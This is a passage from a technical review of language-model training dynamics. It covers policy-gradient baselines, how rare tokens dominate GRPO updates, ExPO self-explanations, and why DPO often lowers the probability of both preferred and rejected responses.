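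A little supervised training beforehand can therefore help a lot. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues used 1 per cent of the labelled prompts and 40 per cent of the usual supervised steps, and reinforcement learning then reached 96 per cent of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus did not help. All these results come from small and medium-sized models, and none involved rewards learned from human feedback.

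An update can also be tiny because the model already strongly favours the sampled token. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives the change in a token's probability when it is raised as about ε² per unit of step if the token starts at 1 − ε, and (1/N) · (1 − 1/N) if it is one of N equally likely tokens. Both results follow from the formula in the previous section. The change is about 0.01 for a token at 0.9 and 0.25 for one of two equally likely tokens.

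They suggest teaching the model several ways to solve each problem before reinforcement learning, so that more than one continuation is likely at the points where solutions diverge. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct use different strategies to write up to 64 correct solutions to each of about 7,100 school mathematics questions, then fine-tuned it on these solutions. After GRPO, this model's pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks was between 2.3 and 6.6 per cent higher than with GRPO alone. This is consistent with the calculation, though the extra training on correct solutions could also have helped in other ways.

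### How the baseline affects commitment

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that subtracting a baseline does more than reduce the variance of the update. Textbooks usually present it as a variance reduction method because it doesn't change the average update. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, with its minimum at some value b*. Baselines of b* + ½ and b* − ½ therefore give the same average update and the same variance, so any difference in training between them must have another cause.

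One experiment compared a lower and a higher baseline on a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy picked the best arm only 0.6 per cent of the time. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on one arm, which was the wrong one in some of the 15 runs. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best arm, though they could take longer. Even the minimum-variance baseline, b*, led some runs to the wrong arm.

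A low baseline makes most weights positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, good or bad. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. In an extreme case with two arms, rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, even the arm with reward 0 gets a weight of +1. At three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of 100 runs got stuck on that arm. A high baseline makes most weights negative, so the policy moves away from its recent choices and keeps exploring.

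Most of their theory is about the natural policy gradient, which divides a sample's update by its probability and so takes very large steps on rare actions. In experiments with the ordinary gradient, baselines had qualitatively similar effects. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reaches the compatible conclusion that the natural gradient has unbounded variance with or without a baseline, and that an expected-reward baseline helps mainly by making the updates less aggressive.

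Higher baselines do not always help language models, however. Hu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem, sampling one response per round and weighting each update by the reward itself. With rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the models learned to solve the problem every time, typically within about 200 rounds. With rewards of 0 for correct and −1 for wrong, which amounts to a baseline of 1, training failed and accuracy on other problems fell in almost every run. The average update is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the training responds to individual samples. Ruling out one option is informative when there are only three arms, but a language model has an astronomical number of possible responses, so a penalty that rules out one bad response is much less informative than a reward that identifies a good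 one.

Rewarding correct answers also backfired in these experiments when the problem was very hard. The model still learned to solve problems that it initially got right less than 5 per cent of the time, usually after about 400 rounds. But its accuracy on the MATH test set (competition problems for secondary-school students) rose at first and then collapsed to below its starting level, in most cases at about the time it mastered the training problem. Weighting by GRPO's advantage prevented the collapse in two of the Llama runs and three of the Qwen runs, but not in the others.

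Training on the raw reward may damage performance on other prompts because it keeps raising the probability of each correct response long after the model has learned the problem. With the advantage, updates stop once every response in a group is correct, because the advantage is then zero. The damage to other prompts must come from shared parameters, since the softmax for one prompt only links the probabilities of responses to that prompt.

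### Which correct samples help most?

When a model never solves a problem, someone has to supply a correct solution to reward. Zhou and colleagues argue that a good positive sample should be reasonably likely under the current model, and that its reasoning should make the correct answer more likely than the model's own attempts do. An expert's solution meets the second condition but often fails the first.

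ExPO gives the model a question with its correct answer and prompts it to explain how to get there. The model wrote these self-explanations in its own style, and they were far more probable under the model than expert solutions. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found more correct steps in them than in the model's unaided attempts. The self-explanations can still be wrong. In one of the ExPO paper's examples, a question about the sides of six cards, the self-explanation reaches the correct answer, 4/5, after stating that the six cards have six sides in total.

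The argument for the first property splits a sample's effect on the success rate into two parts: the change in the sample's own probability and the changes in the probabilities of all other correct responses. The first part is proportional to the sample's probability. Zhou and colleagues treat the second part as negligible for unlikely samples, because the gradients of two texts in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly at right angles unless the texts are very similar. But in the opening example, the second part is larger in magnitude than the first. Raising the fifth response increases its own probability by 0.041 and lowers that of the other correct response by 0.129.

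This effect remains even when the logits' gradients are orthogonal, because every log-probability also contains the shared softmax denominator. The paper's Lemma 1 assumes orthogonality but, as the previous section explained, doesn't show that the effect is negligible. The lemma implies that the cross-term, which measures the effect, increases as an unlikely sample becomes less likely, whereas the accompanying text describes it as decreasing. The proof also holds the other probabilities fixed, although they must change to keep the total at 1. The effect is more likely to be negligible for long solutions, none of which has much probability, than for single tokens, where one option often dominates.

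The paper's appendix appears to have a related mistake in one of its takeaways, which is that raising unlikely samples "will not make minimal changes" to other probabilities. The formula below it describes a logit shift, which changes each other response's probability in proportion to that probability times the sample's. These changes are minimal when the sample is unlikely, so the "not" seems wrong, although the sentence can be true for a gradient step.

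In the five-response example, raising a response increases its own probability by 0.129 per unit of step if it is the first, 0.203 if it is the second and 0.041 if it is the fifth. The first response gains less than the second, despite being the most likely, because it has less room to grow. In relative terms, the fifth gains more than the first, with its log-probability growing by 1.36 compared with 0.22. One small step on a rare response adds little to its probability, but the relative gain compounds if training keeps returning to it. This is why supervised fine-tuning can teach responses that on-policy training would almost never find.

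Raising the probability of the better of two lines of reasoning and lowering that of the other improves the success rate if probability moves directly between them. In a softmax, the better one also takes probability from the remaining lines of reasoning. If it succeeds less often than the model does on average, raising it could therefore lower the success rate. This hardly matters on problems that the model almost never solves, because the average there is close to zero.

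#### Self-explanations against expert solutions

Zhou and colleagues tested ExPO with DPO on two models of 3 billion parameters. The preferred response was either a self-explanation or an expert solution, and the rejected one was the model's own attempt. In the offline runs, the initial model wrote all the self-explanations at the start, while in the online runs the model wrote new ones during training. The table gives pass@4 in per cent on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

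| Model and training | Test set | Self-explanations | Expert solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, offline | MATH | 45.7 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, online | MATH | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, offline | MATH | 54.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, online | MATH | 60.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, offline | GSM8K | 71.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, online | GSM8K | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, offline | GSM8K | 80.1 | 69.6 |
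| Qwen2.5-3B, online | GSM8K | 85.4 | 76.3 |

Self-explanations score higher than expert solutions in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by 7 to 11 points. In the eighth, the online Llama run on MATH, expert solutions score 3.4 points higher, although the paper's caption describes the advantage of self-explanations as consistent.

One study added a term to the GRPO objective that raises the probability of a self-explanation for each problem, so that the model learns something even when all its own samples are wrong. It compared this method, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with plain GRPO and with a version that raises the probability of an expert solution instead. On the 1,324 hardest test problems in MATH (level 5), pass@4 was 23 per cent with self-explanations, 12 per cent with expert solutions and 2 per cent with plain GRPO. Before this training, the model solved only 9 per cent of these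 problems with 128 attempts each. At level 4, the figures were 76, 65 and 39 per cent, and on the easiest problems all three methods scored above 90 per cent.

Expert solutions raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 2 to 12 per cent, even though they were unlikely under the model. This fits the large relative gain of rare samples. Self-explanations raised accuracy by a further 11 points. That supports the first property but doesn't establish it, because self-explanations are not only more likely under the model but also spell out each step, while expert solutions in MATH are often terse. An experiment that varied only the probability of the samples would separate the two effects.

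The advantage over plain GRPO on the whole MATH test set also shrank as model size increased, from 18.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 5.1 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger models may have produced more correct solutions without help, or the less resource-intensive training method that Zhou and colleagues used for them may have contributed.

### Rare tokens can dominate an update

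Even a likely response contains some unlikely tokens, and these can have an outsized effect. When an update raises a token with probability p, the vector of logit changes has a length between about 1 − p and 1.41(1 − p). That length is at most 0.014 for a token with probability 0.99, but at least 0.9 for a token with probability 0.10.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, extend this bound to a network's inner layers, under mild assumptions, and measure the consequences in GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles and sorted the sampled tokens by probability. When they updated only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of all tokens changed in much the same way as in a full update. The probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more in this update than when they updated only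 the tokens above 0.75.

The rare tokens can therefore override what the reward says about common ones. In a full update, tokens with positive advantages should become more likely, but among those above 0.75, slightly fewer than half did. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Tokens below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times as long as the full gradient, with a mean angle of 28 degrees to it, while tokens above 0.8 produced one half as long, at 43 degrees. (A part can be longer than the whole here presumably because each group's gradient is an average over its own tokens.)

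*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) claims that REINFORCE updates unlikely tokens only weakly and concentrates probability on the most likely one. This is compatible with unlikely tokens getting a large push when they are sampled, because the paper's claim is about the average over samples. A token with probability 0.001 gets a push of 0.999 when the model samples it, but the model samples it only about once in a thousand times, so its average push is about 0.001. Rare tokens as a group can therefore dominate a batch even though any particular rare token, including one that would lead to a correct solution, is rarely sampled.

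Yang and colleagues propose two ways to limit the effect of unlikely tokens on the update. The first multiplies each token's advantage by α · p + (1 − α), where p is the token's probability and α is between 0 and 1, so that less likely tokens get smaller weights. The second updates the tokens with probability below 0.5 first and the rest afterwards, so that the second update can correct side effects of the first. On logic puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter model, reweighting improved on plain GRPO by 35.9 per cent, splitting the update by 38.5 per cent, and the two together by 46.2 per cent. Reweighting may be less effective on problems where the correct solution depends on an unlikely token, because it weakens the update on the few occasions when the model samples that token.

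## Why does preference training often lower both responses of a pair?

DPO widens the gap between a preferred response and a rejected one. Both often become less likely, with the rejected one falling further, although one would expect the preferred one to become more likely. Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. On average, the log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of the preferred ones by 11.90. The gap grew by 14.45, as intended, but a fall of 11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely.

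Several groups noticed this effect in 2024, and it is now known as likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites seven papers that report it and lists some of the early explanations. Tajwar and colleagues attributed it to limited model capacity, and Pal and colleagues to the presence of many training examples or tokens. Rafailov and colleagues, in a later paper than the one that introduced DPO, attributed it to the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before preference training. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues applied DPO to Llama 3-8B, preferred and rejected responses both became less likely, on average, in a test set as well as in the training data.

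### The two pushes in a single softmax

In a single softmax with free logits, DPO can't lower both responses, because it raises the preferred response with exactly the same weight as it lowers the other. So the squeezing effect, in which lowering one response can lower many others, isn't enough on its own to explain why both fall.

Write p₊ and p₋ for the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, p for the list of all probabilities, and e₊ and e₋ for lists with a 1 in the position of the preferred or rejected response and zeros elsewhere. Raising the preferred response changes the logits by s · (e₊ − p), and lowering the rejected one changes them by −s · (e₋ − p). The total is

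Δz = s · (e₊ − p) − s · (e₋ − p) = s · (e₊ − e₋)

The terms in p cancel. The preferred response's logit rises by s, the rejected one's falls by s, and no other logit moves. The preferred response's new probability is exactly

p₊′ = p₊ · e^s / (p₊ · e^s + p₋ · e^(−s) + 1 − p₊ − p₋)

The denominator is a weighted average of e^s, e^(−s) and 1, so it is smaller than e^s. The probability of the preferred response therefore rises at every step, whatever the step size and the current probabilities. By the same reasoning, the probability of the rejected response always falls. The probabilities of all other responses are multiplied by the same factor, and to first order their log-probabilities change by −s · (p₊ − p₋). They fall if the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one, and rise if it is less likely.

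Suppose that, of the five responses with probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03, the third is preferred and the fifth rejected. Pushing down the fifth alone would lower the third's probability by 0.029 per unit of step and raise the mode's by 0.129. With both pushes, the third rises by 0.093, the fifth falls by 0.032, and the mode falls by 0.042, so the upward push removes the squeezing effect entirely.

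### Where the two responses part

A real response has a separate softmax at each token position. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the preferred response is "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney", and the rejected one is "The capital is Sydney, of course". The pushes on "The capital is" cancel because DPO raises and lowers the same tokens in the same contexts. At the next position, DPO pushes "Canberra" up and "Sydney" down in the same softmax, so "Canberra" gains. After that, the two responses share no contexts, so DPO only pushes up the tokens that follow "Canberra" and only pushes down those that follow "Sydney". This means that no upward push offsets the squeezing effect in the rejected response's contexts.

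If every context had its own free logits, each token of the preferred response would either keep its probability or gain. The preferred response can fall only if changes in the rejected response's contexts carry over to the preferred response's contexts, which can happen because all contexts share the same network parameters. In Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, the factor K measures this carry-over. The upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the rejected one reach a position through different values of K and start from different predictions p, so the terms that cancelled in the single softmax now leave a remainder, which can have either sign.

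A rough calculation shows how the remainder could add up. Consider one position in the preferred response where five tokens have the usual probabilities and the preferred token is the second, at 0.20. The direct upward push raises its log-probability by 1.02 per unit of step. Now suppose that a position in the rejected response has the same distribution, that DPO lowers the fifth token there, and that 10 per cent of the logit changes carry over. This lowers the preferred token's log-probability by 0.019, so 55 such positions would outweigh the direct push. (The 10 per cent is invented.)

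Upward pushes from the other positions of the preferred response also carry over and counteract the downward pushes, so the result depends on which are stronger. Per unit of step size, training raises the logit of a preferred token with probability 0.9 by only 0.1, but lowers the logit of a rejected token with probability 0.03 by 0.97. The downward pushes are therefore much stronger when the model already gives the preferred response a high probability and the rejected one a low probability.

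### Rejected responses that the model would rarely write

In Ren and Sutherland's explanation, many of the rejected response's tokens start with low probabilities because DPO usually trains on a fixed, off-policy dataset. Lowering them further pushes probability onto the most likely token at each position. As training repeats this across thousands of pairs, the distributions become more peaked at many positions. A preferred response then loses probability wherever its next token isn't the most likely one.

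The most likely tokens don't necessarily make a good response. Ren and Sutherland point out that squeezing reinforces whatever the model already favoured before DPO. They suspect that this reinforcement is why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference training.

DPO pushes less on a pair as its gap grows, because the pair's weight shrinks, but this happens slowly. Mouiche and Bahi calculated the average weight of held-out pairs while Pythia-410M trained on its first 4,500 examples. The weight fell by 43.5 per cent on Anthropic-HH and by 63 per cent on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 picks the better answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which applies the same analysis to models that process both images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already distinguish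 from the preferred ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push on the rejected response can still be disproportionately large.

In this account, long supervised fine-tuning before DPO worsens the fall in both responses' probabilities, because it lowers the probability of the rejected responses and almost all others. DPO then starts from a more peaked distribution and pushes down responses that fine-tuning has made even less likely.

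Ren and Sutherland derive the squeezing effect for the downward push alone and leave how the two pushes interact to future work. They note that the upward push cancels the downward push's influence when the contexts are identical, and they say that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. Real responses fall between these extremes, with some shared contexts and many that are partly similar.

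Unlikely rejected responses are not necessarily bad training data. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with rejected responses from five sources. For each prompt, it sampled eight candidates from each source and scored their likelihood under the reference model. For all five sources, selecting relatively unlikely candidates gave better downstream results than using the source's responses without selection. Such responses may teach the model more about what to avoid, even if lowering their probability has larger side effects. However, they were unlikely only compared with the other candidates, and the least likely of eight candidates from a related model may still be far more likely than a response that a person wrote.

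### Following the probabilities during training

To test their explanation, Ren and Sutherland repeated their supervised experiments with DPO, now using both responses of each pair. They trained small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. They again tracked the average log-probabilities of the training responses and of various others, from paraphrases to shuffled words.

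Every type of response became less likely during DPO, although in some runs the preferred responses rose briefly before they fell. Rejected responses fell fastest, followed by their paraphrases, then paraphrases of the preferred responses. The preferred responses themselves, which got the upward push directly, fell most slowly. This order reflects both the direct pushes on the preferred and rejected responses and the similarity of the paraphrases to them.

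If everything on the list was losing probability, something else had to be gaining it. At each position in each preferred response, Ren and Sutherland took the token to which the model currently gave the highest probability, given the preceding words, and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the training data). For comparison, supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model only to raise the log-probability of the preferred responses, had raised it from −130 to −90.

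The increase is good evidence that DPO made the distributions more peaked. It is weaker evidence about which tokens gained probability, because the most likely token at a position can change during training, and the sum would also rise if a new token took that place and became more probable than the old one had been. All these measurements come from the preferred response's contexts, where nothing pushes the tokens down directly, so the sharpening supports the idea that effects carry over from one context to another. The measurements don't show how much of the sharpening came from the downward pushes.

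In another experiment, Ren and Sutherland ran supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses of Anthropic-HH for 0, 1 or 10 epochs, then applied DPO with the same learning rate. The probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO when the supervised phase had been longer. This fits the account, but the extra epochs both made the distribution more peaked and made the rejected responses less likely, so the experiment can't show which change caused the faster fall.

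They didn't track on-policy DPO because the model writes new training responses as it learns, which makes a fixed list of responses of little use. They also expect on-policy sampling to help for reasons besides weaker squeezing.

### Training on the rejected responses first

If both responses fall because training lowers responses that are already unlikely, making those responses likely first should help. Ren and Sutherland tried this by adding the rejected responses to the supervised phase, so that the model learned to produce both responses of each pair before DPO. Teaching a model answers that DPO will then penalise can make sense because the rejected answers in these datasets are often reasonable, and DPO makes large updates on pairs that the model doesn't yet separate.

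One experiment compared two versions of Qwen1.5-1.8B, using 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH. The standard version had two epochs of supervised training on the preferred responses alone, while the other had two epochs on both the preferred and rejected responses. Both then went through identical DPO. The probabilities of all the tracked responses fell more slowly during DPO in the version trained on both. In that version, the summed log-probability of the most likely tokens dropped at the start of DPO, because the rejected responses were now among the likely ones, and it was clearly lower at the end than in the standard version.

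The two versions then answered 1,000 test questions, and two other language models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, judged which answer was better. The table gives the share of comparisons that the two-sided version won.

| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Before DPO, the two-sided version did slightly worse, as expected, because it had just learned from the worse answers. After DPO, it did better. With about 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.016, so Claude's result after two epochs could be chance, but the other results after DPO are less likely to be. The judges didn't see answers that had degenerated into repetition, which Ren and Sutherland found less common in the two-sided version, so the win rates may understate its advantage.

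Four epochs of DPO worked best. The two-sided model trained for four epochs beat the one trained for six in 63 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 53 per cent of those judged by Claude, so longer training did some harm even with the remedy.

The experiment has a confounder, since the two-sided version was trained on twice as many responses in the supervised phase. A control that added a second acceptable response to each prompt, instead of the rejected one, would show whether the benefit came from raising the probability of the rejected responses. Ren and Sutherland also tested the remedy's effect on answer quality with only one model and one dataset.

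### Tests on other models

Mouiche and Bahi repeated the DPO measurements on two of the smaller models and two with 7 billion parameters, and the results varied widely. On Anthropic-HH, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90 for Pythia-410M and 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it fell by 7.33 for Pythia-410M and rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. Size alone can't explain these differences, because the two 7-billion-parameter models behaved so differently. LLaMA-7B may have learned little, because its rejected responses fell by only 0.88, compared with 10.45 for Qwen1.5-7B.

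They also tested two-sided supervised training, with less encouraging results. On Pythia-410M, the preferred responses fell by 12.20 with this remedy and 11.90 without it. Unrelated responses fell less with it, by 20.27 instead of 27.55, which suggests that it weakened squeezing generally but didn't benefit the preferred response. (The paper's figures for this run are slightly inconsistent. It reports a gap of 8.86 between preferred and rejected responses, but their falls of 12.20 and 23.26 imply 11.06.) Ren and Sutherland, using a different model, had found that preferred responses fell more slowly with the remedy.

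Applying Mouiche and Bahi's gate to DPO tests the cause most directly, because the gate weakens only the downward push. In one version, the push can shrink to 0.7 per cent of its normal strength. On Pythia-410M, the preferred responses then rose by 1.17 instead of falling by 11.90, and unrelated responses fell by only 1.42. The preferred responses rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Continued pressure on unlikely rejected responses therefore likely causes much of the fall. However, the gate also slows the growth of the gap that enters the loss, so the pair keeps a higher weight and the preferred response gets a strong upward push for longer.

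*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) adds a supervised term to a variant of DPO to keep the preferred responses from becoming less likely. Their implicit reward stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while that of the rejected responses fell to −14.2. The paper calls this consistent with squeezing, but the figures could be the same without squeezing, because the added term would keep the preferred responses likely either way. The model still lost ability on some tasks outside the training data, so keeping the preferred responses stable doesn't guarantee that the rest of the distribution is unharmed. The paper doesn't identify what caused the lost ability.

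These studies found that preferred responses became less likely in models including Llama 3-8B. All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in today's much larger models.

### Explanations that do without squeezing

One of the early explanations, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises, relies on a general fact about probability distributions. Let π_ref be the reference model and π the model after DPO. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

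E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The KL divergence on the right measures how much the two distributions differ, and it is never negative. Any training that changes the model must therefore lower the average log-probability of responses sampled from the old model. If supervised fine-tuning has made the preferred responses typical of the reference model, DPO must lower their average log-probability too.

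The argument shows that DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses only if they are distributed like the reference model's own samples, so the fall is not inevitable, contrary to that summary. In the five-response example, the same response is preferred every time, so the condition fails and that response's probability can rise. Where the condition holds, the argument also predicts a fall after thorough supervised training, so Ren and Sutherland's experiment with 0, 1 and 10 epochs doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The argument may explain part of the general decline that they attribute to squeezing, but it doesn't predict which responses will become more likely.

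Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the fall in both probabilities to the DPO loss itself. The loss is derived from a problem that rewards good responses and penalises the model for moving away from the reference model on any response. They prove that the same loss also follows from a second problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, usually two per prompt, so the model can move probability to unlisted responses without a penalty. If some unlisted response earns at least as much reward as the listed ones, the best policy for this second problem gives each listed response, preferred or rejected, at most 1/e (about 37 per cent) of its original probability. The bound is 1/e because the KL penalty's generating function, t · log t, is smallest at t = 1/e.

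This shows that the loss allows a solution in which both responses become less likely. The result concerns the best policy for the second problem, so it doesn't establish whether gradient steps on a real network reach such a solution, or how quickly. Pipano and colleagues propose a different penalty that is smallest at a ratio of 1, which removes this particular reason for the listed responses to become less likely.

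Yang, Jiang and colleagues give most weight to the similarity between the two responses, which the squeezing explanation leaves out. In one UltraFeedback pair they quote, the preferred and rejected answers are both "Female."

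## What happens when the preferred and rejected responses are alike?

If the two responses in a pair are identical, as in that example, the two pushes cancel and the model doesn't change. Pairs that are merely similar can do more harm. Write g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, taken over all the model's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters by s · (g₊ − g₋), so to first order

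Δ log π(y₊ | x) = s · (‖g₊‖² − ⟨g₊, g₋⟩)

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The preferred response loses probability when the inner product exceeds the squared length of g₊, a condition that *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also derives. An inner product can't exceed the product of the vectors' lengths, so training on a pair can lower the probability of its preferred response only if g₋ is longer than g₊. This can easily happen after supervised fine-tuning, which tends to shorten g₊ by making the preferred response likely.

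*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave likelihood displacement its name and examined when it happens in language models and where the lost probability goes. The paper calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

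### One prompt, one token

In the simplest experiments by Razin and colleagues, each run uses a single prompt and one-token responses. The prompts come from the Persona dataset and ask whether the model would make a given statement. After a short supervised phase on 1,000 such prompts, the researchers picked one at random and trained the model on it with DPO for 100 steps, using a pair such as "No" preferred over "Never". They ran each pair ten times with different prompts and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable training can't explain the results. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over runs, and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

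| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall in the preferred token | Gaining tokens with the same meaning | Gaining tokens with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" and "yes" after a space | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space | several forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes" and "yes" after a space | none listed |
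| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", and "No" after a space | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | several forms of "yes" | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | several forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only in the three cases where the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. When the pair was "Yes" over "No", the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which are separate tokens.

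These experiments show that displacement does not require several of the conditions proposed in early explanations. They used only one training example and one-token responses, and a model with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity to learn one preference. Displacement also occurred without the supervised phase. The preferred response's probability then fell by between 0.10 and 0.99, although tokens with a different meaning gained probability only in Gemma-2B. With IPO, a preference loss similar to DPO's, the preferred response's probability fell by between 0.01 and 0.87.

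The falls in the table overstate the lasting change, because each is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, and the preferred token often rose first. The paper's appendix lists the tokens that had gained most since the start of DPO at steps 5, 25 and 100. In four of the six cases, the preferred token's probability was on average between 0.18 and 0.86 higher after 100 steps than at the start. The paper formally defines displacement by comparing the model before and after training, and by that definition it seems to have occurred in at most two of the six cases.

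The gains for tokens with opposite meanings were also temporary. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5 of training on "No" over "Never", but by step 100 nearly all the gains had gone to "no" and "No" after a space. No token with the opposite meaning remained among the largest gainers at step 100 in any of the six cases. A temporary effect can still matter, because ordinary preference training goes through its data only a few times and may stop before the model recovers.

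### How shared vectors cause the fall

The last part of a language model turns a list of numbers into logits. The network reads the text so far and produces a vector h, the hidden state. Each token z in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, W_z, called its unembedding, and its logit is the inner product of the two:

logit of z = ⟨W_z, h⟩

For a pair of single tokens, a DPO step of size s adds s · h to the preferred token's unembedding and subtracts s · h from the rejected token's. If only these unembeddings moved, the logits would be independent and the preferred response's probability couldn't fall. Razin and colleagues raise this point against squeezing as a full explanation. But the step also moves the hidden state by s · (W₊ − W₋), which changes the logit of every token z by s · ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩, even if z isn't in the pair.

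An invented example has three tokens and uses vectors of two numbers. The hidden state is (0, 1). The first number in each token's unembedding vector places the token on a scale from denial to agreement, and the second measures how well it suits the prompt. The logits are 2, 1 and 0, as in the toy model at the beginning. Changes are given to first order, per unit of step size.

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in logit | Change in probability |
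|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 2) | 0.665 | +1 | −0.215 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 0.245 | +6 | +1.145 |
| Never (rejected) | (−4, 0) | 0.090 | −9 | −0.929 |

"Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving the hidden state from "Never" towards "No" also moves it towards "Yes". The logit of "No" rises, but that of "Yes" rises six times as much, so "No" loses probability. The deciding factor is that the gradient of "Never" is 3.4 times as long as that of "No". The two gradients are not especially similar in direction, with a cosine of only 0.39 (a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction).

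With repeated steps of 0.1, the probability of "No" falls from 0.67 to 0.61 after the first step and to 0.47 after the third, when "Yes" overtakes it at 0.53. "No" leads again by the sixth step because its unembedding has kept growing in the direction of the hidden state. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" also rose early, but the probability later went mostly to other spellings of "no".

Theorem 1 of *Unintentional Unalignment* covers this situation with any number of tokens. For very small steps, the log-probability of the preferred token changes at the rate

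w · [ m − (1 − p₊ + p₋) · ⟨W₊, W₋⟩ − Σ_z p_z · ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩ ]

Here w is the pair's positive weight, and the sum runs over all tokens outside the pair. The first term is

m = (1 − p₊) · ‖W₊‖² + p₋ · ‖W₋‖² + (1 − p₊ + p₋) · ‖h‖²

which is never negative, so only the other two terms can make the preferred token fall. One grows with the alignment between the preferred and rejected tokens' unembeddings. The other grows when likely tokens outside the pair align with the difference W₊ − W₋. In the example, m is 4.54 and these two terms subtract 3.40 and 1.47, which leaves a rate of about −0.3.

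The preferred token risks losing probability when its unembedding and the rejected token's share a direction but still differ considerably. The most similar pairs don't always fare worst, because if the two unembeddings were identical, their difference would be zero, the hidden state wouldn't move, and the preferred token would gain probability.

According to Theorem 2, the log-probability of any token outside the pair changes at the rate

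w · [ ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩ + c ]

where c is the same for all these tokens. The ones that gain most are therefore those whose unembeddings align best with the difference, whether or not they resemble the preferred token. Unembeddings are known to encode some aspects of meaning as directions, so this explains how an opposite can gain.

Razin and colleagues checked the geometry by splitting W₊ − W₋ into a part parallel to the preferred token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six cases. The gap was widest for "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, where the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16. For "Sure" over "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, the lengths were 0.71 and 0.67. Two unrelated vectors of equal length would give equal parts, so this check supports the explanation only weakly.

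### Longer responses

In a response of many tokens, each position has its own hidden state, while all positions share the unembeddings. Write h₊ₖ for the hidden state from which the model predicts the k-th token of the preferred response, and h₋ₖ′ for the corresponding state in the rejected one. Theorem 3 adds these terms to the bracket in Theorem 1, whose alignment terms now apply to the first tokens of the two responses:

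− Σₖ Σₖ′ α⁻ₖₖ′ · ⟨h₊ₖ, h₋ₖ′⟩ + Σₖ Σₖ′ α⁺ₖₖ′ · ⟨h₊ₖ, h₊ₖ′⟩

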